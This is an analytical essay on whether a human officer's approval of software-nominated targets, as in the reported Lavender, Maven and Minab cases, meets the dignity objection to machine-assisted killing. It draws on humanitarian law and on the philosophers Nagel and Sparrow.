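# Does a Human Decision to Fire Answer the Dignity Objection When an AI System Picked the Target?

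## What is an AI-nominated target, and what does the dignity objection say?

An AI-nominated target is a person or place that software proposes for attack and that a human must approve before anyone uses force. The software is a kind of decision-support system, a program that analyses data and recommends options to a human who decides. Armies have long used simpler systems built on hand-written rules, while newer ones learn patterns from large bodies of data. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reports that the newer systems are regularly used in current wars, mostly in the planning before any shot is fired.

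Many people hold that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates that person's dignity. On this view, called the dignity objection, the killing wrongs the person even if it is lawful and accurate. Militaries that use decision-support systems can reply that an officer, not a machine, made the decision. The general form of this reply is the human-approval claim, which is that a human decision to fire is enough to meet the dignity objection.

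### From data to a strike

Nomination and killing happen at different stages of an attack. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute condense American, NATO and Australian doctrine into a four-stage cycle. Commanders first set the goals. Staff then identify targets, build target lists and choose the means of attack. Forces carry out the mission, and analysts assess what it achieved. In real operations the stages overlap and loop back, so a decision to kill can begin at any stage before the shot.

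A system that nominates people works mainly at the list-building stage. The ICRC's 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* mentions satellite images, sensor readings, social media feeds and mobile phone signals as data sources. The software compares its data on each person with a target profile, the set of features used to mark someone as a target. Analysts can write the profile by hand, or a learning program can derive it from the records of people the army already suspects. If a man's daily movements and contacts resemble theirs, he becomes a candidate.

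The comparison often produces a score. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 100 and that the army sets a threshold *t*. The software then lists everyone whose score is at least *t*. A lower *t* includes more real fighters but also more people who are not fighters. Someone in the army has to make this tradeoff, and lowering *t* can put a man on the list overnight even if he has done nothing new.

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in war, follows one such nomination. The story is fictional and its makers are critics of the technology, though they say that armies use the same tools in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. A phone enters an area that an army is watching. Software translates a message from the phone as "launching soon", and no human translator is free to check it. The system matches the phone to a thirty-year-old called Christo, whose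 risk score is seven out of ten, exactly the army's threshold for classing someone as an enemy fighter. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence: some social media posts, the share of his online contacts who belong to the enemy force, six phone calls, and three trips near a base. She skips part of it and confirms the rating. Her commander quickly signs off and sends a drone to watch the site.

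Christo's analyst at least has a file about one man. In list-based approval, a human accepts or rejects entries one after another from a list that staff or software produced in advance. After either kind of approval, forces still have to find the person. Software can help with that too, for instance by alerting operators when a listed man's phone reaches a given place, as Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly does. The officer who approved the entry, the operator who receives the alert and the pilot who releases the bomb may be three different people.

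### How an autonomous weapon differs

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention; the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI defines it in much the same words. It need not be sophisticated, and some writers count landmines. The humans who use one decide in general terms, by fixing the types of target, and the weapon applies those terms to whatever its sensors detect. Blanchard and Bruun contrast this with a decision-support system, where a human also decides whether to attack each particular target. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a human believes the output and acts on it.

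The boundary is less firm in practice, because a single setting can separate the two categories. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without the operator. Drawing on earlier work, the international lawyer Marta Bo argues that until force is used, the targeting software in both kinds of system proposes targets in the same way, by matching sensor data against profiles that people encoded beforehand. The human-approval claim therefore relies entirely on the approval step.

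### The rules of war that matter here

International humanitarian law, or the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Its central rule is distinction. Henckaerts's *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law*, which summarizes a large ICRC study of rules that bind states through their general practice, states that the parties must at all times distinguish between civilians and combatants and may direct attacks only against combatants. In a war between states, combatants are all members of the armed forces except medical and religious personnel.

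Status-based targeting means attacking someone because they belong to an enemy force, whatever they are doing. The law allows it, so a soldier asleep in barracks is a lawful target. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) cites an ICRC commentary to support the view that members of armed forces and armed groups are open to attack at any time. American soldiers learn to distinguish status from conduct. Once commanders have declared a force hostile, a soldier may shoot its members without waiting for a hostile act.

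Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009), written for the ICRC, sets three tests that an act must meet to count as direct participation. The act must be likely to hurt one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects. The harm must follow directly from the act or from a coordinated operation that includes it. The act must also be designed to help one side at the other's expense. Preparing for the act, travelling to it and coming back all count as part of it. A civilian who goes home afterwards and stays there regains protection but can still be prosecuted.

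This scheme is hard to apply to armed groups, whose members may wear no uniform and farm by day. Melzer uses the term "continuous combat function" for a lasting role in a group that involves taking a direct part in hostilities. A person with that role is no longer a civilian and may be attacked for as long as the role lasts. Every Casualty's *Combatant status*, a note for people who record war deaths, compares this position to membership of a national army. Melzer's guidance is the ICRC's interpretation of the law. It does not bind states, and not all the experts the ICRC consulted agreed with it.

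A uniform makes a soldier's status visible. When a person wears no uniform, the attacker must infer his role from indirect evidence, and scoring software is one way to do this for many people at once. Under Henckaerts's list, whatever the method, each party must do everything feasible to verify its targets and to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. In Melzer's reading, an attacker in doubt must presume that the person is a protected civilian.

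Nobody may attack a fighter who is hors de combat (out of the fight), whatever his status. The ICRC definition covers a person who is in the enemy's power, who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend himself because of wounds or sickness, provided that he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The law also forbids commanders to order that there be no survivors.

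### The objection and the reply

These rules require the attacker to find the right target and limit harm to others, but they don't mention what else goes on in the attacker's mind. The dignity objection starts from that omission. In their 2019 article *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer criticize the usual argument against autonomous weapons, that machines cannot tell civilians from fighters. If that were the whole problem, they argue, better machines would solve it, and killing soldiers by machine would already be unobjectionable. They reject both conclusions because soldiers have dignity too. In their account, the victim becomes a "data point" in a machinery "that has no conception of what it means to take a human life", and this is wrong whoever the victim is.

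They also respond to the objection that victims are just as dead whatever kills them. They argue that a death without an intentional and meaningful decision behind it is arbitrary and denies the person recognition as a human being. They add that a society in which no one carries the burden of killing risks losing touch with basic humanitarian norms.

Dignity is a disputed idea. The ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) compares two philosophers' accounts. James Griffin grounds human rights in our capacity to form a conception of a worthwhile life, while John Tasioulas grounds them in a special moral status that comes with human nature. On either account, fighters and civilians have the same basis for their rights. Sceptics question whether dignity gives us a reason to object to machines making life-or-death decisions. *No Right To Mercy* (Zając, 2020) argues that the notion remains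 under-defined and reads dignity arguments as positing moral rights for combatants that the existing law of war does not contain. *Non-conscious on conscious violence* (Haiden, 2025) states the common view that machines should not decide whether a human being lives or dies, then asks why not.

The claim that human approval answers the dignity objection draws on the objection's own wording. Rosert and Sauer set as the minimum requirement that life-and-death decisions be "made by humans", and an officer who approves an AI-nominated target is a human making a decision. For the same reason, many militaries stress that they keep a "human in the loop", someone whose command the system needs before it can deliver force. *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026), a post on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, argues that requiring a person to authorise a strike has fostered the mistaken belief that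 the person can therefore assess it meaningfully. That criticism is about lawfulness, but a similar problem arises for dignity. "Made by humans" may mean that a human decides, or it may mean that the decision is made in a way only humans are capable of. Human approval always meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second depends on what exactly the objection demands.

### Five demands

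Drinkall (2025) sorts the dignity literature into two strands in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, a study of how language models pick targets in simulated wars. The status claim is that no one may reduce persons to objects of instrumental calculation. The agency claim is that decisions affecting fundamental rights must come from accountable human deliberation. This sorting takes up only a sentence and a footnote, and it is coarse but useful. The two strands contain five things that an objector may demand of a killer, and a killer could meet some of them and not others.

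Two of the demands belong to the status claim. One is no reduction to a profile, which means that the killer must not treat someone as nothing more than a match with a set of features. Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, makes this complaint about decision support as well as autonomous weapons, warning of systems that treat people "en masse as objects to be processed". The other is no message of contempt, which means that the way of killing must not express the view that the person, or the population he comes from, counts for little. This demand concerns the meaning of a practice, so the killer's private feelings do not settle whether it is met.

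The agency claim requires considered judgment, meaning that someone must weigh the reasons for killing this person, with enough time and information to decide against it. Drinkall calls this "meaningful human deliberation" and contrasts it with passive acceptance. The usual worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds two more worries, the opacity of the software and the use of statistical inference where the law calls for qualitative judgment. The ICRC's submission describes approval without such judgment as a "human rubber stamp".

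The ability to refrain also fits best under agency. The killer must be able to hold back because he has doubts, because the person is surrendering, or out of mercy towards someone he could lawfully kill. Only surrender and the other hors de combat cases are covered by a firm rule. Zając is suspicious of mercy because it goes beyond the law.

Recognition belongs to both strands. It means treating the person killed as a person whose own features and claims count in the decision, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow has built a well-known argument on it. The killer must recognise the victim's status, but recognising is something an agent does. A rule against reducing people to data would not by itself ensure it, because a killer might refuse to rely on any profile and still never think about the victim.

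### A case

Suppose an army is fighting an armed group whose members wear no uniform. Its software scores the adults of a district from 0 to 100 and lists everyone who reaches 80. Elias scores 84. He changes his phone often, calls known members of the group and drives past one of its depots most weeks. At two in the afternoon his entry comes up on an officer's screen, with a photograph, the score and a home address. The officer has a long list to get through, and she takes twenty seconds to check that the photograph shows a man and approve the entry. A source reportedly gave the same time for reviews of names from Lavender, an Israeli system, in a passage that Bo quotes. At nine in the evening Elias's phone reaches the address, an operator gets an alert, and an aircraft bombs the house without anyone having looked at the entry again.

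The example assumes that the software was right. Elias has been laying mines for the group for a year, so he has a continuous combat function. He is alone in the house. The example also assumes that the strike is lawful, although whether a twenty-second check could satisfy the duty to verify a target is a serious legal question. These assumptions deliberately favour the army because the dignity objection is supposed to hold even when the army lawfully kills the right man.

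The details can then be changed one at a time. The officer might have an hour and a full file on Elias, or the same twenty seconds and a file that she cannot read. Analysts might have drawn up the list by hand from the same profile. An artillery crew might have shelled the house without knowing his name. Elias might have tried to surrender at eight o'clock, six hours after the approval and an hour before the bomb. The army might let the alert release the bomb with no officer involved, which would make the arrangement an autonomous weapon. Or the list might hold ten thousand names from the district instead of his alone.

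## What is known about how humans review machine-made target lists?

Some reviews of targets in Gaza were reportedly as brief as the twenty seconds the officer took to approve Elias, but the evidence about how real reviewers work is limited. The evidence from Gaza is mainly anonymous testimony, much of which the Israeli military rejects. The evidence from the American campaign in Iran is mostly leaks about one strike, from an inquiry that the Pentagon had still not published in late October 2026.

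### Lavender and the check for a man's voice

The fullest account is *‘Lavender’* by the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024), an investigation that the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call published that April. His sources are six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and worked directly with AI systems that generated targets. A senior officer he calls B. supplied many of the details that people now quote.

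Lavender nominates people as targets. By the officers' account, it learned the features of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and the smaller Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for those features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Four of the officers said that Lavender marked about 37,000 people, most of them as junior members. B. described this figure as a peak, because the total changed with the rating threshold.

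The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) is a different system, which nominates buildings that the army believes militants use. The Conversation reports that a former intelligence officer described it as "a mass assassination factory". Tech Brew cites a former Israeli chief of staff as saying that one of the army's AI systems could generate about 100 targets a day, up from about 50 a year. Both remarks are about output, and neither indicates how long anyone looked at each building.

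Abraham's sources describe a sharp change in how the army reviewed people as targets. In earlier wars it reserved the label "human target" for senior commanders, whom it might bomb at home even with civilians around. Before each strike an officer had to cross-check the evidence of the man's rank, find his address and establish when he was there. Staff could do that by hand for a few dozen names. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people in Israel, the army extended the label to every member of Hamas's armed wing. B. said the army did not know who the junior members were, because it had not routinely tracked them.

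The officers said that for about two weeks Lavender served only as an extra aid. Intelligence staff then checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections by hand and found that 90% had ties to Hamas. After that, the army let officers adopt the lists wholesale, and they no longer had to find out why the software had picked someone or look at the underlying intelligence.

The only remaining check for suspected junior members was to confirm that the target was a man. Neither armed wing has women in its ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said he could tell from the voice. He said he spent 20 seconds on each target, reviewed dozens a day, and contributed nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

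This check could catch only one kind of mistake, and the officers mostly described others. Lavender sometimes marked militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled a militant's. According to B., the usual error arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. A reviewer listening for a male voice would then hear one and approve the wrong man.

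After approval, staff copied names into tracking programs. One of these, called "Where's Daddy?", followed thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them entered his family home. The officer then marked the house for bombing. Fairly junior staff could choose whom to track. One source recalled adding about 1,200 names in a day, without asking anybody, because the number of attacks had dropped. Sometimes the bomb hit the house when the target was elsewhere, because no officer had verified in real time that he was home.

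The officers said that in the first weeks commanders set a limit on how many civilians a strike on any junior suspect's house could kill. One source said the limit was 20 and another said 15. B. remembered 15 in the first week, when staff hardly counted, then five, then a higher number again. On several occasions the army authorized more than 100 civilian deaths to kill one senior commander. For junior men it preferred unguided bombs, which are cheaper and bring down the whole building. Staff reportedly applied the limit across the board and did not weigh each strike, which is the important point for the quality of review.

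In an attack on a junior suspect, people therefore set the threshold, entered the name in the tracker, listened for a male voice, and compared the household with the permitted number before a pilot released the bomb. If the officers are right, none of these people had to ask whether this particular man was a fighter.

The officers' accounts are more credible because they spoke from first-hand experience about conduct that reflects badly on themselves. They disagreed about whether the conduct was wrong. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and another officer argued that verifying a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time. Yet those who defend the short review and those who regret it describe much the same thing, which also supports the account. But the 20-second figure comes from B. alone, and it is hard to reconcile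 with his other statements that "We didn't go through them one by one" and that a marked man became a target the moment he was at home. Perhaps the procedure changed from week to week, or he had different stages in mind. The wide press coverage does not add independent witnesses, since +972 shared its officers' accounts with the Guardian, as Fortune (2024) reported.

### The Israeli military's answer

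In a published reply to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies having any AI system that identifies terrorists or estimates how likely someone is to be one. It says that what journalists call a system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources about members of armed groups, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. It also says that information systems only help analysts, and that IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's additional restrictions.

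The IDF says its staff assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each target individually and do not approve strikes by category. It says it does not attack when the harm would be excessive, which commanders must judge from what they know before the strike, not from the results. It also says it chooses munitions to suit the target and its surroundings. It argues that unguided bombs are standard in developed militaries, that its aircraft make them precise by calculating a release point, and that the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided. It rejects outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

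In the rest of its reply, the IDF accuses Hamas of fighting from homes, hospitals, mosques, schools and UN facilities and of using civilians as a shield. It says that members of an organized armed group are lawful targets, that its policy on this did not change during the war, and that it investigates exceptional incidents. On 7 April 2024 a spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, made similar points, which UPI (2024) reported as a defence of Lavender's use in collecting and analysing information about alleged Hamas targets.

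Much of the IDF's account is compatible with the officers' testimony, because an army's directives can require independent examination while its staff treat a voice check as the examination. The IDF's denial that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes also does not rule out that it bombed thousands of houses. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), which compares the two accounts, notes that the IDF does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

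The accounts do conflict on two points. The first is whether commanders fixed the number of permitted civilian deaths in advance, where it is the officers' word against the IDF's. The second is whether Israeli intelligence uses software to predict who is a militant. The IDF denies this, but Abraham obtained footage and slides of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, an elite intelligence unit. The speaker described a program that finds "dangerous people" through their likeness to known militants, and said that the army had used it in May 2021. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", he explained, though he insisted that people make the final decisions. The quoted passages do not name Lavender and cannot confirm B.'s figure of 20 seconds, but they describe the kind of system that the IDF says it does not use.

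Later work made the criticism more specific but did not settle the facts. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI almost nine months into the war, concludes that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to outsiders. It adds that the evidence available then suggested the IDF used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four of the army's digital tools and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Flawed entries make a short human check more dangerous, but the finding is not evidence of how short the check was.

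### What the numbers imply

If the officers' figures are right, checking 37,000 entries at 20 seconds each would take 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours. One reviewer working eight hours a day would finish in 26 days. This assumes that every entry got exactly one check, that B.'s pace was typical, and that reviewers took no breaks. It leaves out the time staff spent locating people and estimating who else was in the house.

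The same calculation shows what a longer review would have required. The three-minute row uses the time the analyst had in the Airwars story about Christo, and the figure of 100 reviewers is arbitrary.

| Time per entry | Total for 37,000 entries | One reviewer | 100 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 26 days | about 2 hours |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | 231 days | just over 2 days |
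| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 4,625 days | 46 days |

Spending an hour on every name would have occupied a hundred analysts for a month and a half, which is a lot for an army at war but not impossible. Spending three minutes on every name would have taken them about two days. If "dozens" means sixty, B.'s checks took up twenty minutes of his day. He surely had other duties, but the 20 seconds look more like the time it takes to recognize a man's voice than the most that anyone could spare. The length of the check depended on what the army wanted it to establish, as the officer who thought junior militants not worth the manpower indicated.

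The other well-known calculation is that if 10% of Lavender's 37,000 entries were wrong, it marked about 3,700 people who did not belong to Hamas. This estimate depends on several assumptions, some of them shaky.

First, the 90% figure comes from a sample of "several hundred". A random sample of 300 has a usual margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, so the true number of wrong entries could be anywhere from roughly 2,400 to 5,000. Second, staff took that sample about two weeks into the war, at whatever threshold then applied. B. said that they attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that the software then at times brought up "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". Errors would have been more common among those extra names, and if the 37,000 include them, 3,700 is too low.

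The result also depends on what counted as a correct answer. The checkers tested for affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than the lasting combat role that, in Melzer's reading of the law, makes a person lose his protection from attack. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. A man whom the checkers counted as a correct result may therefore have been a clerk. On the other hand, the voice check would have removed some of the women marked by mistake. The figure of 3,700 also refers to people marked, and nobody has published how many of the 37,000 the army attacked, so it cannot be used as a count of people killed by mistake.

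### Maven and the pace of the war in Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American staff planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program, where users plan a strike by clicking and dragging. Work that once took hours or days now takes minutes. The program can also suggest targets, help to rank them and recommend munitions, and language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarize documents for it. KTVZ describes a Palantir video in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed how the software identifies possible targets and moves them into a "workflow" for leaders to consider. Staff used to do this by hand across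 eight or nine systems.

All of this makes Maven a decision-support system, and the American military insists that it is one. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", said Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command (the headquarters running the war), in remarks that Democracy Now! broadcast. He added that AI tools can turn processes that used to take hours or even days into seconds. Cooper was talking about sifting data, so his remark isn't comparable to B.'s 20 seconds. He did not say how long an officer spends on an approval.

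American and Israeli forces struck some 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, according to *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, published by the Canadian policy institute CIGI. The Decoder, a technology news site, repeats earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials described a smaller role to The New York Times (2026), saying that Claude does not create targets itself and only helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. Although the strike and suggestion figures are similar, none of these reports establishes how many of the targets struck that day began as software suggestions.

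Vision of Humanity reports that the military set a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, and reads Cooper's remark about seconds as apparent confirmation that it met the goal. His remark does not establish that. Even if the military did meet the goal, 3.6 seconds is the pace of a whole organization. If *n* officers work in parallel, each has 3.6 × *n* seconds per decision, so a hundred officers would have six minutes each. Reviewers may have had far less time than that, or more, and we cannot tell which from the goal alone. The goal also does not specify that a "tactical decision" means approving a target.

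Albergotti's sources, former military leaders who know how the United States chooses targets, describe a slower procedure for fixed sites. Central Command keeps a list that the military has built up over decades and that military lawyers scrutinize. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, human reviewers check again that each target is legitimate. If they notice an anomaly, they can have a computer compare satellite images pixel by pixel. The sources say AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. They were describing normal practice, though, and did not know whether anyone followed it fully in the first hours of this war.

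Tech Brew reports that in American military testing, as of 2024, the Maven software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with about 84% for human analysts. The testing involved tasks like telling a truck from a tree, which is narrower than reviewing a target list because it did not include judging whether a building had changed its use.

Sometimes the military cannot determine what its software contributed. After American strikes in Iraq in February 2024, the chief technology officer of Central Command said that machine-learning algorithms from Project Maven had helped identify the targets. Airwars identified a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, as the one civilian whose death the Pentagon later acknowledged. According to Tech Policy Press, when asked about reports of AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq that year, the Pentagon said it could not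 determine whether anyone had used AI. A military with no record of whether software proposed a target is unlikely to have a record of how carefully an officer reviewed the proposal.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials said at least 175 people died, most of them children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

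The New York Times obtained the preliminary findings of the military's inquiry in March. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It was fenced off from the base some time between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images showed new public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt and walls in blue and pink. But the Defense Intelligence Agency sent Central Command data that still labelled the building as a military target, and officers there used the data to set the coordinates. Before the findings leaked, one source told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the list identified the building as a factory and an approved target, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area.

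Investigators considered whether AI models or data-crunching programs had caused the mistake. In early reports, officials told the Times that this was unlikely and that the probable cause was ordinary human error, and Albergotti's sources agreed. Albergotti argued that software would probably not have made this mistake, because a closer comparison of images or an internet search could have revealed the school. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) drew the legal conclusion that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

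Later accounts add possible causes of the strike. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a CNN report in which three sources said that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the strike. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but targeting staff missed the note, partly because their computer systems did not exchange information. In September, *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarized Bloomberg's account of the inquiry, which by then included compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems as well as the outdated intelligence. EconoTimes relays Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the school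 site as a target. It also reports that retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision.

These accounts are more compatible than one would expect from the argument over whether humans or AI were to blame. The false label was in a database that people maintained. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reports that, according to Pentagon officials, Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so a recommendation from Maven could easily have repeated the label. Human reviewers had the last chance to notice the error and did not. If CNN's sources are right, people received warnings that the data was old and went ahead anyway, so this was not a simple case of automation bias.

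All of this comes from unnamed officials or second-hand summaries of what they said, and the inquiry has moved slowly. Investigators gave Central Command their findings in April. Egypt Independent reported that, according to an official, the delay since then reflected failures that went back years. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in mid-October that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the midterm elections. As of late October, Maven's exact role was unresolved.

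Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir nevertheless made dozens of changes to the platform in response to the episode. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in civilian use. Staff must also refresh planned targets more thoroughly before commanders authorize strikes. The remedy for a failed human check was thus partly a better machine check, which is reasonable if the aim is accuracy but does less for anyone who thinks the human check matters in itself.

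*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covers a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 where witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to secure real control over AI-enabled decisions. The article also reports that critics at the hearing said AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results. These warnings cast doubt on a distinction that some military men rely on. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air attack in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that what matters is whether AI supports or controls the chain of decisions that leads to a strike. By that test, an officer who has no time to disagree with a recommendation would still count as deciding, at least on paper.

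### Lists of places

The American target lists for Iran consisted mostly of places. Central Command's long-standing list covers fixed sites such as bases, and it included the school in Minab as a building. The campaign also included strikes on Iranian leaders, but for the most part nobody in this process rated individual Iranians or approved them one by one as targets.

This limits what we can learn from Iran about the dignity objection. The children at Minab died because staff did not know that they were there. No profile of them existed, so the demand that people not be reduced to profiles has little relevance. The demand for considered judgment does apply, because someone should have asked who was inside the building before approving it as a target. But that question would have been just as necessary if clerks had compiled the list on paper, and ordinary precautions under the law of war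 already require it.

Lavender is the harder case for the human-approval claim because its entries were people, and each was approved by name or phone. Even so, the target at the end of the process was a place. "Where's Daddy?" matched a man on the list to an address, and an officer then marked the house, the last step before the pilot acted.

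## What does it take to engage an enemy as a person?

An officer who marks a listed man's house because he has come home is about to have him killed, but under the recognition demand, she must still treat him as a person. It isn't obvious that anyone can do both. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued during the Vietnam War that soldiers can, and Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, later based his argument against autonomous weapons on Nagel's account.

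### Nagel on hostility

In *War and Massacre*, Nagel (1972) tries to explain why some acts of war are wrong even when they would save lives on balance. Utilitarians choose the act with the best results, whereas absolutists look first at what they are doing to people, and hold that nobody may deliberately kill civilians or prisoners whatever the results. Nagel offers a qualified defence of absolutism. Unlike pacifism, absolutism permits killing on a large scale, so he has to explain which killings it permits and why.

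Nagel starts from the claim that war is a relation between persons. Hostile treatment must be a fitting response to something about the person who receives it. An attacker must therefore direct his hostility at the people who provoke it, and at the thing about them that provokes it. Nagel gives the example of a candidate who thinks his election opponent would be a disaster, and who could blackmail him by threatening to reveal that his wife is an alcoholic. The blackmail might work, but her drinking has nothing to do with why the candidate opposes him. In war, a soldier who machine-guns a man throwing grenades at his position treats that man as a human being, because he aims at the threat the man poses. If the soldier instead shot the man's wife and children to distract him, he would be using them as mere means.

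The general principle behind these examples is that whatever we intentionally do to another person must be "aimed at him as a subject". It should show an attitude to him and not only to the situation, and he should be able to recognise himself as its object. Without this, Nagel writes, an attack becomes "a purely bureaucratic operation". That can happen because the attacker's real quarrel is with someone else, or because he has no hostile attitude to anyone and is taking the easiest path to a goal. The second description fits the Israeli source who added some 1,200 names to a tracker because attacks had dropped.

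Nagel also tentatively suggests a test, which is whether the attacker could justify the act to the victim. A soldier can say "It's either you or me" to the man he is bayoneting, but nobody could tell the people of Hiroshima that they had to burn to give their government an incentive to surrender. A utilitarian who thought the results good enough would be willing to say it, but Nagel replies that this would really be a justification to the world at large, which the victim is expected to appreciate as a reasonable man. On his view, someone who treats another person horribly may owe him a reason that comes from their relation to each other.

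Engaging an enemy as a person requires very little of a killer in some ways. Nagel reports in a footnote someone's remark that, on his view, shooting at a person establishes an "I-thou relationship". The killer need not know the enemy's name or hate him. He also need not think him guilty, because Nagel uses "innocent" to mean currently harmless. A soldier may kill a gentle conscript who is driving a tank towards him, but not a wicked hairdresser who supports the enemy government. So it matters that Elias lays mines, and his character is irrelevant.

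Two features of Elias's death are hard to reconcile with this account. The first is that he is at home at nine in the evening and threatens nobody, whereas the grenade thrower is dangerous now. Nagel separates combatants from others by their "immediate threat or harmfulness", which on a strict reading would protect Elias until he next picks up a mine. But Nagel also says that an army is a threat because its members are armed and use their arms for certain objectives, and he counts contributions to arms and logistics as contributions to the threat. On that broader reading, a man who has laid mines for a year and means to go on is still a proper object of attack. The second is that Elias never learns that anyone is attacking him, so he cannot understand the attack in any way. The same is true of every successful ambush. It seems best to take Nagel to mean that if Elias did learn why the army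 bombed him, he could see that the reason was about him.

Nagel's principle covers whom an attacker may attack and how, assuming that killing in war can be justified at all. He does not claim to have explained that justification. In another footnote he admits that he is not sure why we may try to kill those who are trying to kill us, instead of merely trying to stop them with force that may turn out to be deadly.

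### Sparrow's argument against killer robots

Before he uses Nagel, Sparrow (2016) concedes in *Robots and respect* that the case for autonomous weapons is stronger than critics allow, and that in restricted settings such weapons might distinguish lawful from unlawful targets well enough. He therefore looks for an objection that would hold even if they did so perfectly.

1. The rules that protect civilians and limit force against fighters rest on respect for the humanity of everyone involved, and not just on the good results of following them.
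2. This respect requires an interpersonal relationship between the killer and the target, a relationship that can only hold between agents.
3. To stand in that relationship, the killer must acknowledge the morally relevant features that make this person a legitimate target. In doing so the killer also grants that the person might have had a right against attack.
4. When an autonomous weapon decides to attack, nobody does this.
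5. An autonomous weapon therefore kills without respect for its victim's humanity, even if it only ever attacks lawful targets.

Someone who thinks the rules of war exist to reduce suffering will reject the first step. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Sparrow treats as his main opponent, argues that robots would be an ethical improvement on human soldiers if they followed the rules better. Sparrow replies that this argument depends on judging conduct by its results, which is the point in dispute. The third step goes beyond Nagel, who requires the attack to be aimed at what is threatening about the enemy. Sparrow also requires the killer to acknowledge that threat, aware that they might have reached a different conclusion.

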